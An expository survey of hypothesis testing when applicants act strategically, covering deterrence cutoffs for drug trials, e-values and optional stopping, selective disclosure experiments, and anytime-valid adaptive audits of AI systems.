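The approver first commits to a test. The applicant then decides whether to pay *C* for a trial, and it earns *R* if it wins approval. Suppose a bad product passes with probability α. An applicant with a bad product expects to earn α*R* from the trial, so it stays away if

α*R* < *C*, or equivalently α < *C*/*R*

If a trial costs a tenth of what approval is worth, any false approval rate below 10% is low enough to deter weak applicants. Good products pass more often, so their owners may still find the trial worthwhile.

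Suppose the applicant in the running example knows its product's quality, each test costs 0.1 and all results are public. If the approver requires a lead of 1, an applicant with a bad product will try one test, because a 1/4 chance of approval is worth more than 0.1. If the approver requires a lead of 2, the same applicant won't test at all. Continuing after one pass would be worth only 0.15, and a 1/4 chance of getting that far is worth less than the first test costs. An applicant with a good product keeps testing until it wins approval or falls four failures behind, and it wins approval 98.9% of the time. The approver gains 0.49 on average, compared with 0.23 when the applicant knew no more about the product's quality than the approver did.

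The approver now knows that every product it tests is good. It would like to skip the test, but if applicants expected that, the owners of bad products would apply too. Tetenov's approver is therefore tempted to demand less evidence than it promised to require, which is the opposite of the temptation in Henry and Ottaviani's model.

Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, uses this model to explain why ordinary hypothesis tests limit false approvals first and try to avoid false rejections only after that. This priority is hard to justify if the choice of test has no effect on which products people submit. An approver that wanted to minimize its worst possible loss would then have to reject everything, since any other rule lets some bad products through. An approver that minimized its largest expected regret, weighing both kinds of error equally, would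 approve whatever did better in the trial, which amounts to a 50% cutoff. To use a one-sided 5% cutoff, it would have to weigh false approvals 102 times as heavily as false rejections. If applicants respond to the test, however, a false approval rate below *C*/*R* deters them from submitting bad products, and the approver's worst possible average payoff is zero.

Tetenov shows that an approver with a prior should always set a somewhat easier standard than this rule, because the extra bad products it attracts are only slightly bad and more of the good ones pass. As the share of bad products among potential applications approaches 100%, the best cutoff approaches *C*/*R*. The approver has little chance of measuring that share, because the applicants it deters never appear in its records.

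### Drug trials as bets

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a $10 million trial that passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug expects to earn $5 million from approval, which is $5 million less than the trial costs, so it does not run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects a profit of $40 million and runs the trial. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs will be useless. Lowering the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5% would again make them unprofitable to test.

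They apply the same reasoning to three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming a company spends $50 million on its final trials. Testing a useless drug is worthwhile for the company if the reward for approval exceeds this cost divided by the false approval rate.

| Route | What approval requires | Useless drugs that pass | Break-even reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Success in two trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
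| Modernized | Success in one trial with a stricter cutoff | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Accelerated | Success in at least one of two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The standard route therefore discourages companies from seeking approval for drugs they know don't work, except for the most profitable drugs. On the accelerated route, a useless drug that could earn $10 billion has an expected profit of $444 million. Bates and colleagues say this route is looser than the FDA's typical practice, but the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

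Under FDA's new default of a single trial, the break-even reward would be $2 billion if that trial cost $50 million and had to meet the usual cutoff of 0.025.

Tetenov (2017) reaches a more relaxed conclusion in his slides, *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*. He divides an average trial cost of $119.2 million by an average profit of $802 million, which gives a cutoff of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the cutoff is 2.7%. Bates and colleagues assume a lower cost because a bluffing company would run the cheapest trial it could. Their calculation also leaves out some deterrents to bluffing, such as lawsuits, reputational damage, and insurers that won't pay much for a drug with weak evidence.

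### Repeated attempts

A company that finds one attempt unprofitable will not want to make several, Tetenov points out, because it has to pay for each trial before it sees the result. We can extend the example from Bates and colleagues to see what happens when one attempt is profitable, a calculation they do not make themselves. Suppose that attempts are independent, each costs *C*, and the approver judges each one separately. A company with a useless drug needs 1/α attempts on average to succeed, so if it keeps trying, its expected profit is

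*R* − *C*/α = (α*R* − *C*)/α

The expected profit from trying until success has the same sign as the expected profit from one attempt, α*R* − *C*. When approval is worth $100 million, trying until success loses $100 million on average. When it is worth $1 billion, the company makes 20 attempts on average, at a total cost of $200 million, and its expected profit is $800 million, twenty times that from one attempt. If companies keep trying, every useless drug eventually gets approved. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 95% of approved drugs would be useless.

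The deterrent depends on every attempt costing the full amount. Suppose the first test costs $10 million and each rerun costs only $100,000. At a 5% false approval rate, a company with a useless product and a reward of $100 million can expect to pay $11.9 million in total and make a profit of about $88 million, so that rate no longer keeps it away. The approver would have to reduce the rate to about 0.11%, whereas 10% was low enough when the company could try only once. If reruns were free, no rate above zero would keep the company away.

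Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that costs matter in a similar way when one study tests several hypotheses. If the cost of research rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, the approver does not need to correct for that number. If the cost is the same however many are tested, the approver does need to correct, for example by dividing its cutoff by the number of tests. An approver could correct for cheap reruns in the same way, but only if it knew how many there had been.

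### Contracts that make bluffing unprofitable

Bates and colleagues extend yes-or-no approval to a "statistical contract", in which the applicant pays for a trial and the result caps what it may earn from its product. The contract may offer the applicant several formulas for this cap. It is incentive-aligned if a bad product's average cap is no higher than the cost of the trial, whichever formula the applicant chooses.

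They prove that a contract is incentive-aligned exactly when each cap, divided by the cost of the trial, is an e-value, meaning a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 for a bad product. In the drug example, the trial costs $10 million and the cap is $100 million after a pass and zero after a failure, which gives values of 10 and 0. A useless drug passes 5% of the time, so the average is 0.5 and the contract is incentive-aligned. Raising the cap after a pass to $1 billion raises the average to 5, so the contract is no longer incentive-aligned.

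A second theorem is that a contract gives the approver the best possible worst-case payoff if and only if it is incentive-aligned. Under such a contract, no bad product is profitable to test, so applicants with bad products stay away and the approver's average payoff cannot fall below zero. Under any other contract, some bad products are profitable to test, and the approver loses on average when nearly all potential applicants have such products.

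Bates and colleagues recommend letting the applicant propose any incentive-aligned formula it likes. To maximize its profit, it will choose the most powerful test with a false approval rate of *C*/*R*. For a $10 million trial, this means a 1% test if the market is worth $1 billion and a 10% test if it is worth $100 million. The approver doesn't need to know the size of the market, because a company that understated it to get the easier test would have to accept a cap of $100 million. The cap would be hard to enforce because FDA does not regulate prices or profits.

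The contract can also cover a trial run in stages. When the applicant pays for another stage, its cap rises, and the result of that stage then multiplies the cap by an e-value. An applicant with a bad product cannot expect a profit, whatever rule it uses to decide when to stop. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends this framework to adaptive trials in which a regulator decides how widely the company may market its treatment.

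### Applicants who are not sure

Few companies know for certain that a drug is useless, and deterring those that do may not be enough. In the example with a $100 million reward, a company that puts the probability of a useless drug at *q* expects to make a profit if

(0.05*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)) × 100 > 10

This is true for any *q* below 93%. If every applicant's *q* were just under that limit, 47% of approved drugs would be useless, even though a company that was certain its drug was useless would not apply.

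Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, derive this limit in general. If β is the probability that a good product passes, and applicants care only about their average profit, then

share of approved products that are bad ≤ α(β*R* − *C*) / ((β − α)*C*)

They also show that no lower limit would hold for every group of applicants. The approver in the running example will tolerate at most one bad product in four approvals. To guarantee this in the drug example, the approver would need a false approval rate of about 2.8%, assuming power stayed at 80%. A rate below 10% is enough to deter companies that know their drugs are useless.

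Tetenov found that *C*/*R* can still be strict enough when applicants are unsure of their product's quality. In his model, a slightly bad product does only slight harm and a very bad one rarely passes, whereas Shi and colleagues count every bad approval as equally harmful. His result also requires that rewards not rise too steeply with quality. In a counterexample where a good product earns ten times as much as a useless one, an applicant tests a product that it thinks has a 90% chance of being harmful, and the approver loses on average.

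Applicants who dislike risk need more confidence before they will pay for a trial. Shi and colleagues estimate how much this would help the FDA, assuming a trial costs $200 million, the company has $5 billion, and a useless drug would earn $800 million if approved. The table gives the largest possible share of useless drugs among those approved.

| Route | Reward for an effective drug | Company indifferent to risk | Highly risk-averse company |
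|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1 billion | 0.25% | 0.23% |
| Standard | $50 billion | 13.5% | 5.1% |
| Modernized | $1 billion | 2% | 1.9% |
| Modernized | $50 billion | 56% | 31% |
| Accelerated | $1 billion | 20% | 19% |
| Accelerated | $50 billion | 94% | 84% |

These are worst cases, and the true shares could be far lower. In every row, a company that was sure its drug was useless would not apply. The high figures come from companies that would pay for a trial with a small chance of a $50 billion success. Risk aversion does the most to deter these gambles. But if the approver underestimates how cautious companies are, it may choose a cutoff so strict that nobody applies.

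### Applicants who choose the size of the trial

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model an applicant who chooses how many patients to enroll. A company with a bad drug enrolls as few as the rules allow, because a larger trial costs more and makes a lucky result less likely. A minimum trial size therefore works partly by raising the cost of applying.

They define a critical cutoff at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as existing treatments would break even. Such a drug's chance of passing equals the cutoff whatever the size of the trial, so the critical cutoff is the cost of the smallest permitted trial divided by the reward, the same ratio as Tetenov's. With any stricter cutoff, companies with bad drugs still don't apply, but fewer good drugs win approval, so the approver should never set the cutoff below the critical level. It may want to set it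 higher if false rejections do enough harm.

A looser cutoff can make the approver's record look worse by raising the rate of false rejections among the drugs companies test, even though more good drugs win approval. This happens because the looser cutoff encourages companies to test drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones, and many of these fail their trials.

For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, Hossain and colleagues put the critical cutoff between 0.1 and 0.2 and conclude that FDA's usual 0.05 is too strict for such drugs. However, their typical fixed cost of about $650 million includes research and development. A company with an abandoned compound has already paid for much of that, and only the money it still has to spend can deter it. If that were $50 million, as Bates and colleagues assume, the critical cutoff would be 0.01.

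If applicants know their product's quality and can spend as much as they like on a trial, the approver might not need the results. In Tetenov's 2014 draft, good products earn more than useless ones and harmful products earn less. The approver can require every applicant to spend exactly what a useless product would earn, and approve all those that do. Harmful products would lose money and good ones would still make a profit. Tetenov left open whether an approver should discourage some trial designs in more realistic cases.

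### Rewards that differ or that the approver cannot observe

A single cutoff cannot suit every product. At a trial cost of $50 million, deterring a useless drug that would earn $10 billion requires a false approval rate below 0.5%, but 5% is enough for one that would earn less than $1 billion. If the approver applies 0.5% to both, some good drugs with small markets will fail the test or never be tested. Shi and colleagues suggest that the FDA might use a looser cutoff for less lucrative drugs. The US Orphan Drug Act instead makes trials for rare diseases cheaper and approval more valuable. This encourages companies to develop good drugs, but it also lowers *C*/*R*, so a given cutoff deters fewer bad ones.

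Deterrence depends on how much a bad product would earn, which is harder to estimate than the sales of successful drugs. Hossain and colleagues argue that an ineffective drug would rarely become a blockbuster, because the market and later monitoring would expose it. Shi and colleagues assume such a drug would earn at most $800 million, while the calculations by Bates and colleagues go up to $100 billion. For a $50 million trial, these figures imply cutoffs of 6.25% and 0.05%, respectively.

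The approver could let applicants sort themselves by offering several tests at different prices, as in *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025). Each applicant chooses one test or stays out, based on what it privately believes about its product.

Adusumilli and Vemulapati (*Designing persuasive experiments*, 2026) propose a rule that does not require the approver to know costs or rewards. They note that applicants have reason to misreport these figures and that the law often requires a regulator to treat all applicants alike. Under their rule, the applicant proposes a trial design, including when the trial will stop, and the approver refuses any design whose expected benefit to society is below a fixed minimum. They suggest setting this minimum at the benefit of a conventional trial.

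In the running example, if the applicant stops as soon as passes outnumber failures by one, the approver's average gain is zero, so it would refuse that design. Requiring two passes in two tests raises the average gain to 3/16. If the approver adopts 3/16 as its minimum and tests are free, the applicant can propose a design that gets every good product and 5/24 of the bad ones approved. This design gets 60% of all products approved, compared with 31% under the two-test design, and the approver's average gain is still 3/16.

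Using past clinical trials to set the prior, Adusumilli and Vemulapati estimate that their designs would need over 48% fewer patients on average than conventional trials with the same social benefit, saving a company nearly $6 million. But the rule requires both sides to agree on a prior. An applicant that privately knows its product is bad can propose the same design as everyone else, and in the running example it would do so whenever the trial costs less than 5/24 of the reward.

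## Statistical tests that remain valid whenever testing stops

An approver that judges products by p-values has to account for every look the applicant takes at its data. It can agree with the applicant on the looks beforehand and use stricter cutoffs. If it cannot foresee when the applicant will look or stop, it can ask for e-values instead, which keep the false approval rate below a chosen limit under any stopping rule.

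### Planning the looks in advance

In a group-sequential trial, the company and the regulator agree on interim analyses and a cutoff for each. The cutoffs keep the total chance of a false approval at a chosen level, which statisticians call α (alpha). Pocock's method uses the same strict cutoff every time. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed cutoffs that are extremely strict at first and become less strict as data accumulate.

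*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) calculates cutoffs of this second kind for a trial with 20 looks, up to 200 patients in each group and an α of 2.5%. The table gives four of them, each as the number of standard errors by which the new treatment must be ahead.

| Patients per group so far | Standard errors required | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.59 | Practically zero |
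| 50 | 4.29 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 0.001 |
| 200 | 2.15 | 0.016 |

A trial with a single analysis would require 1.96 standard errors, so the 19 earlier looks make the last one only slightly harder to pass. But the company has almost no chance of stopping at the first few. Pocock's cutoff makes it easier to succeed early but harder to succeed at the end.

Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, lets the timing of interim analyses vary. The company and the regulator agree on how much of α the trial may have spent by each stage of data collection. Under a proportional schedule, for example, an analysis at 30% of the planned data could bring the total spent to 30% of α. If the final result is inconclusive and the company then enrolls more patients, it has no α left, and another test could raise the overall false positive rate above α.

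### Evidence as winnings from a bet

E-values are quantities that average at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. They got their name only a few years ago, but statisticians have used such quantities for most of a century, according to Ramdas and Wang (2024) in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen (2026), in *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment*, explain them using the example of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis.

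In the running example, a bad product passes one test in four, so a fair bet on a pass returns $4 for each $1 staked. Suppose the gambler starts with $1 and always stakes two thirds of the money on a pass. A pass leaves 1/3 + 4 × 2/3 = 3 times as much money, and a failure leaves one third as much. The average multiplier is

- for a bad product, 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1
- for a good product, 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/3

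The gambler's money measures the evidence that the product is good. With this stake, the money equals the likelihood ratio, and no other stake makes it grow faster in the long run if the product is good. The running total is an e-process, meaning that it gives a valid e-value whatever stopping rule the applicant uses.

If the approver requires evidence of 1/α, Ville's inequality limits its false approvals:

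P(evidence ever reaches 1/α, if the null hypothesis is true) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler makes at most *n* bets and stops early if the money reaches 1/α. No stopping rule can turn fair bets into a profit on average, so the average final amount is at most 1. If the money reaches 1/α with probability π, the average final amount is at least π/α, because the money never falls below zero. Therefore π is at most α. This holds for every *n*, so it also holds when the number of bets has no limit.

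For an α of 5%, the threshold is 20. The evidence in the running example moves through 3, 9 and 27, so it passes 20 once the product has three more passes than failures. As with Savage's urn, the probability that a bad product ever gets that far ahead is 1/27, or 3.7%. A good product takes six tests on average to get there.

The rate is below 5% because the evidence jumps from 9 to 27, overshooting the bar of 20. A careful gambler with $9 would stake only 41% of it, so that a pass would bring the total to exactly $20 and a failure would leave $5.33 instead of $3.

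Any bar gives a valid limit on false approvals. Under the rule in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026), an approver that only weighs its losses would set the bar at 3, the break-even lead of one pass. A bar of 20 is for an approver that must approve fewer than 5% of bad products, whatever its prior.

### When the approver does not know how bad a bad product is

The bets above are fair only if bad products pass at most a quarter of the time. If they might pass more often, the approver can set the odds for the highest pass rate it considers possible. If that rate is one half, the odds are even, and a gambler who stakes half the money multiplies it by 1.5 after a pass and by 0.5 after a failure. Ville's inequality then limits false approvals to 5% for any pass rate up to one half.

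A pass and a failure together multiply the evidence by 0.75, so they no longer cancel out. An applicant that needed many tests to get a few passes ahead therefore has weaker evidence than one that gained the same lead in fewer tests, as Barnard thought it should. With this protection, a good product needs about 24 tests on average instead of six.

Drug trials usually compare two groups, and the regulator does not know how many patients would respond without the drug. Sokolova and Sokolov deal with this by betting on pairs of patients, one from each group. The money grows by a fixed percentage if only the treated patient responds, shrinks by the same percentage if only the untreated one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the drug is useless, the first two outcomes are equally likely whatever the response rate, so the bet is fair. If 35% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients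 respond, the best percentage to stake is 37%, and the trial needs about 131 pairs on average for the money to grow 40-fold, the threshold that corresponds to an α of 2.5%.

Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a two-group study with 100 looks at the data. Their e-value procedure, designed to keep the false positive rate at or below 5%, gave false positives in 2.2% of simulated studies, compared with 37.6% for an unadjusted p-value cutoff.

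### Running another study because the last one was promising

Suppose a company's first study ends two passes ahead, with an e-value of 9. That is encouraging but short of 20, so the company pays for a second study, which ends one pass ahead, with an e-value of 3. The approver can multiply the two e-values to get 27, even though the company would not have run the second study if the first had gone badly. Statisticians call this optional continuation.

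Let E₁ and E₂ be the e-values of the two studies. If the product is bad, E₂ averages at most 1 whatever happened in the first study. Therefore

average of E₁ × E₂ = average of [E₁ × (average of E₂ given the first study)] ≤ average of E₁ ≤ 1

If the company decides against a second study, E₂ is 1. The company may also use the first study to choose the size and design of the second. The same argument covers any later studies.

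P-values can't be multiplied this way. If a company ran two independent trials of a useless drug and multiplied their p-values, the product would fall below 0.05 about 20% of the time. Statisticians can correct for this when they know in advance that there will be two trials, but the correction changes with the number of trials.

The approver has to multiply all the studies' e-values, including those below 1, and the studies must all test the same claim. Sokolova and Sokolov warn that studies in drug development rarely test exactly the same claim, because patients and outcome measures differ from one study to the next.

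### The price in statistical power

Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials of a useless drug and 50,000 of one that raised the response rate from 30% to 45%. Each trial had up to 200 patients per group and 20 looks at the data. The target false approval rate was 2.5%.

| Rule for success | Useless drugs that pass | Effective drugs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| P-value below 0.025 at any look | 14.8% | 93.3% |
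| O'Brien–Fleming-type cutoffs | 2.5% | 86.1% |
| E-value of at least 40 | 1.2% | 72.3% |
| Bayesian rule with an adjusted threshold | 2.0% | 68.8% |

The e-value rule had 14 percentage points less power than the planned cutoffs. It also let through only half as many useless drugs as allowed, leaving part of its error allowance unused.

The loss is small when a drug has a large effect but becomes severe as the effect shrinks. With five looks and response rates of 10% and 30%, the e-value rule detected 97.8% of effective drugs and the planned cutoffs detected 99.9%. With rates of 30% and 40%, they detected 26.2% and 54.7%. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial with the death rates seen in the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone for COVID-19, which were 22.9% with the drug and 25.7% without it. With 2,000 patients per group, the e-value rule detected the benefit 31% of the time.

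A badly chosen stake reduces power even more. In the main simulation, staking 10% of the money instead of 31% cut the power to 12%, though false approvals stayed below the limit.

They report that the ranking reverses if someone checks the data after every pair of patients, with 75% power for e-values and 10% for the planned cutoffs. This comparison is doubtful because the planned cutoffs let through 4.3% of useless drugs in that simulation, so the adjustment meant to limit this to 2.5% had failed. In large samples, an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule with continuous looks needs a final cutoff of about 2.24 standard errors, slightly above the 2.15 for 20 looks, and should lose very little power. The better reason to choose e-values is that nobody can say in advance when the looks will come or whether the trial will continue past its planned end.

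Baas and colleagues show that much of the lost power can be recovered when the maximum size of the trial is known. The usual stake is best for a gambler who can go on forever, so their method bets more aggressively when the evidence is behind schedule and more cautiously when it is ahead. Suppose one patient remains, the gambler has $12 and needs $20, and a successful bet doubles the stake. If the drug works 80% of the time, the usual rule is to stake 60%, so a win would bring the total to only $19.20, while staking two thirds would bring it to $20.

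In calculations for a trial of up to 50 patients with no comparison group, in which 10% would respond to a useless drug, ordinary e-values did worse than a standard design that stops early when success or failure becomes likely. E-values tuned to the size of the trial did as well as that design or better. However, a tuned e-value may fall to zero near the planned end of the trial, and it then stays at zero however many patients the company adds.

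### The same test in two vocabularies

Drug regulators have more than 30 years of experience with adaptive designs, which let a company change the size of a trial or drop a treatment partway through. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, June 2026) showed that these designs are formally equivalent to tests built from e-values.

After each stage of a trial with an adaptive design, statisticians calculate *A*, the largest chance of false approval that the rest of the trial is allowed to have, given the data so far. *A* starts at α, and for a useless drug its average never exceeds α. The drug passes when *A* reaches 100%. Dividing *A* by α gives an e-value, and multiplying an e-value by α and capping the result at 100% gives *A*.

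In the running example, the evidence at a lead of 2 is 9, so *A* is 9 × 5% = 45%. The approver could now let the applicant replace all its remaining tests with a single new one, as long as bad products pass it no more than 45% of the time. Bad products reach a lead of 2 with probability 1/9, so the chance that a bad product gets that far and then passes the new test is at most 45% × 1/9 = 5%.

The two fields use this freedom differently. Adaptive designs usually spend all of α, so the evidence ends at either 1/α or zero, and a failed trial leaves no evidence to combine with later data. Tests based on e-values often leave some of α unspent, but an applicant that ends with evidence of 9 can return with more data. Brannath and Fischer point out that no test can fully achieve both aims. The equivalence may make e-values easier for regulators to accept. Sokolova and Sokolov note that FDA's guidance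 on adaptive designs requires control of false approvals but does not mention e-values.

### Omitted runs and the best of several products

Ville's inequality covers an applicant that chooses when to stop, provided that every result is counted. It does not protect against hidden runs. An applicant with a bad product could test in secret until it got three passes in a row, which would take 84 tests on average, and then submit only those three, so that the evidence would appear to be 27.

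An applicant with poor early results has a strong reason to start over. After two net failures the evidence is 1/9, so reaching 20 takes five net passes, compared with three in a new experiment. Baas and colleagues observe that starting a new experiment can be more efficient than continuing from a very small e-value. But if the approver judges the new experiment separately, the applicant has had two chances, and the limit on the probability of a false approval rises from 5% to 10%.

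Choosing the best of several products causes a similar problem even if the applicant hides nothing about the one it submits. For example, an applicant might test two bad products once each and report the larger e-value.

| Result | Probability | Larger e-value | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 1/16 | 3 | 3 |
| One passes | 6/16 | 3 | 5/3 |
| Neither passes | 9/16 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
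| Average over all results | | 1.5 | 1 |

The larger of the two e-values averages 1.5, so it is not itself an e-value. Their average is always a valid e-value, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. This holds even if the products are closely related, such as two versions of the same AI model. *E-values* (2019) shows that multiplying also works if the results are independent, but then one poor product can cancel the evidence for a good one. If nothing is assumed about how the results are related, the simple average is essentially the best method that treats all the e-values alike, according to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020).

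With ten independent bad products and unlimited testing, the chance that at least one reaches a lead of 3 is 31%. An approver that knows there were ten can raise the threshold for each from 20 to 200, which requires a lead of 5. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is then 4%. But the approver has to know how many products there were, and a complete record of the submitted product's tests does not show how many others the applicant dropped.

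AI developers routinely make this kind of choice when they test settings for a finished model, such as how much randomness to allow in its answers. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, explain that picking the setting with the best measured score does not guarantee that it meets a safety requirement, because the score may be partly due to luck. Their methods test every candidate and limit the errors across the whole set.

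### Adaptive audits of AI systems

E-values also suit tests in which the choice of each question depends on the previous answers. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to stop evaluating a language model once the margin of error is small enough. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) consider an auditor who looks for a system's weak spots and has time to check only a few dozen answers. The auditor deliberately picks hard cases, so the results cannot estimate the system's average accuracy. They can show whether the system has a failure mode, defined as a group of at least 5% of inputs on which accuracy falls below a required level.

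The audit tests two opposed null hypotheses:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means the system has failed the audit.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor, within a budget of *m* observations, will find a failure mode and keep testing it. Rejecting it means the system has passed.

Suppose the required accuracy is 85% and the auditor bets that the model is only 50% accurate on a suspect group. Each wrong answer multiplies the evidence against the null hypothesis that the model meets the requirement by 0.50/0.15 = 3.3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.50/0.85 = 0.59. Three wrong answers in a row are enough to push the evidence past 20. The auditor may switch groups or change the bet after any answer.

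Evidence for passing can accumulate only after *m* observations. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because the auditor might still find a failure mode with the rest of the budget. The two null hypotheses cannot both be true, so the audit can test each at 5% and still have at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true one.

In their main experiment, they took 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark and simulated a system that was weak in chemistry. The auditor could check up to 250 answers, with *m* set at 40. An auditor that already knew about the weakness could prove it with 15 to 25 answers. Auditors that had to discover it, using a neural network to predict where the system would go wrong, needed more answers but still did much better than auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. When the system had no failure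 mode, none of the methods reported one.

Zhou and colleagues also audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer answers than the fixed plans to show that the system fell short of the required 83%.

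A pass is harder to interpret, because a failure mode that the auditor will never find makes both null hypotheses false. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had serious weaknesses. These passes were statistically correct, because they showed only that those auditors would not find the weaknesses. For a pass to mean that the system has no failure mode, the auditor's method must eventually find any that exists, and the budget must be large enough. An applicant that can choose its auditor therefore has reason to choose a weak one.

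## Laboratory experiments, simulations and surveys of researchers

The models in earlier sections assume that applicants stop at the right moment and that approvers know how much to discount the evidence they see. Economists have tested both assumptions by paying volunteers, many of them students, to play simplified versions of the game. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the product's true quality, what the applicant left out and what each player stood to gain. But the players have only a few dollars at stake and an hour or two to learn the game. A drug company may have billions at stake and statisticians to advise it, so it could behave more like the applicants in the models than students do. The risk of a lawsuit may also restrain it in ways these experiments do not reproduce.

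### When people stop testing

*Information gatekeepers* (Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey, 2012) reports an experiment in which two opponents could each pay for more public information about an unknown fact to influence a decision-maker. In theory, each should stop paying once the evidence reaches a certain limit, as in the equilibrium models with public results. If information becomes more expensive for one opponent, that player should collect less and the other should collect more. Players responded to costs in both ways.

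Players departed from the theory 15% of the time. The error rate was 39% for testing too much and 8% for testing too little, which fits the overall figure if the theory called for stopping in a little under a quarter of the decisions. Players became gradually less willing to continue as they approached and passed the predicted limit, rather than stopping abruptly at it. They improved little over 40 rounds.

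Too much testing can help the approver when every result is public. Suppose that in the running example each test costs 0.1 and the approver requires passes to exceed failures by two. The applicant should quit when failures exceed passes by one. If it continues until they exceed passes by two, it wins approval for 90% of good products instead of 69%, and for 10% of bad ones instead of 8%. The approver's average gain rises from 0.23 to 0.30, while the applicant's falls only from 0.20 to 0.18, a loss it could easily overlook.

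Optional stopping can also mislead the person doing the testing. Soo and Rottman (2018) let people sample repeatedly from two options before judging which was better. Those who stopped right after a rare outcome chose as if they gave that outcome too much weight.

### Showing the best results

In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the applicant can choose which results to show. They recruited 414 students at two New York universities. In each round, a computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. A's made up 45% of the balls in the red urn and 10% in the yellow one. The applicant saw the urn's color and all the balls drawn, and could show the approver at most one or at most three of them. The approver, who knew how many balls the computer had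 drawn, then stated the probability that the urn was red. The applicant earned more when the stated probability was higher, and the approver earned more when it was more accurate.

In the last 15 rounds, 56% of applicants showed the best available balls at least four times in five. When applicants had only one ball, they often hid it if it was bad, and the approver saw nothing about a third of the time. When they had 10 or 50, they nearly always showed as many as they could, so a rule requiring them to show the full number would have made little difference.

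When the urn was yellow, a minority of applicants avoided showing balls that would make it look red, even though this reduced their earnings. Farina and colleagues call them deception-averse. In the version with three balls shown out of 50, they made up 17% of applicants and earned an average of 51 points per round, compared with 65 for those who always showed the best balls. A company might also employ such people, but the experiment cannot show whether they would decide what the company submits.

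Approvers became more skeptical when applicants had more balls to choose from, but not skeptical enough. When the applicant had only one ball and it was an A, the average guess was 0.82, which matches Bayes' rule (0.45/(0.45 + 0.10)). When the applicant had 50 balls and showed an A, the average guess was 0.64. A yellow urn produces at least one A in 50 draws with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, so the right guess would be 0.50 if every applicant showed its best ball. The deception-averse applicants made an A somewhat more informative than that, but guesses in the 50-ball version were still about 10 percentage points too high on average.

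The next table measures information by the correlation between the urn's color and the approver's guess, which would be 1 if the approver always learned the color and 0 if it learned nothing.

| Balls drawn | Balls the applicant may show | Predicted | Available to a perfect approver | What approvers learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
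| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |

In an experiment with students as approvers, the students learned more than twice as much when applicants could show three results instead of one, if the applicants had ten to choose from. When applicants had 50 to choose from, showing three did not help. This fits Felgenhauer and Schulte's argument that an approver must ask for more passes when hidden runs are easy to do. The students had an easier task than most approvers because they knew exactly how many results the applicant had.

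### Choosing where to test

An applicant can also be selective before a test begins, by running it where success is most likely. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) mentions trials of an energy-saving program run by the company Opower. Results from the first ten sites, which the company chose, substantially overstated the program's average effect at the next 101.

In one experiment, a project consisted of two bins of 50 balls. Each bin was entirely red or entirely blue with equal probability, and each red ball was worth one point to the approver. The applicant opened one bin in view of both players. The approver then either rejected the project or gave up 10, 40 or 70 points to approve it. The applicant earned 100 points from approval. In half of the rounds, the applicant first learned the color of one bin in secret. The applicant's best strategy was then to open that bin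 if it was red and the other if it was blue.

Cotton (2017), in a discussion of *Persuasion Bias in Science*, describes a strategy of drawing one piece of evidence and then deciding whether to report it or draw another. Applicants followed this strategy 84% of the time. An approver should expect the project to be worth 75 points after seeing a red bin that the applicant chose blindly, but only 67 if the applicant knew the color of one bin. A blue bin implies a value of 25 points after a blind choice and zero after an informed one, because an informed applicant would have shown the first bin if it was red and switched to the other only if it was blue.

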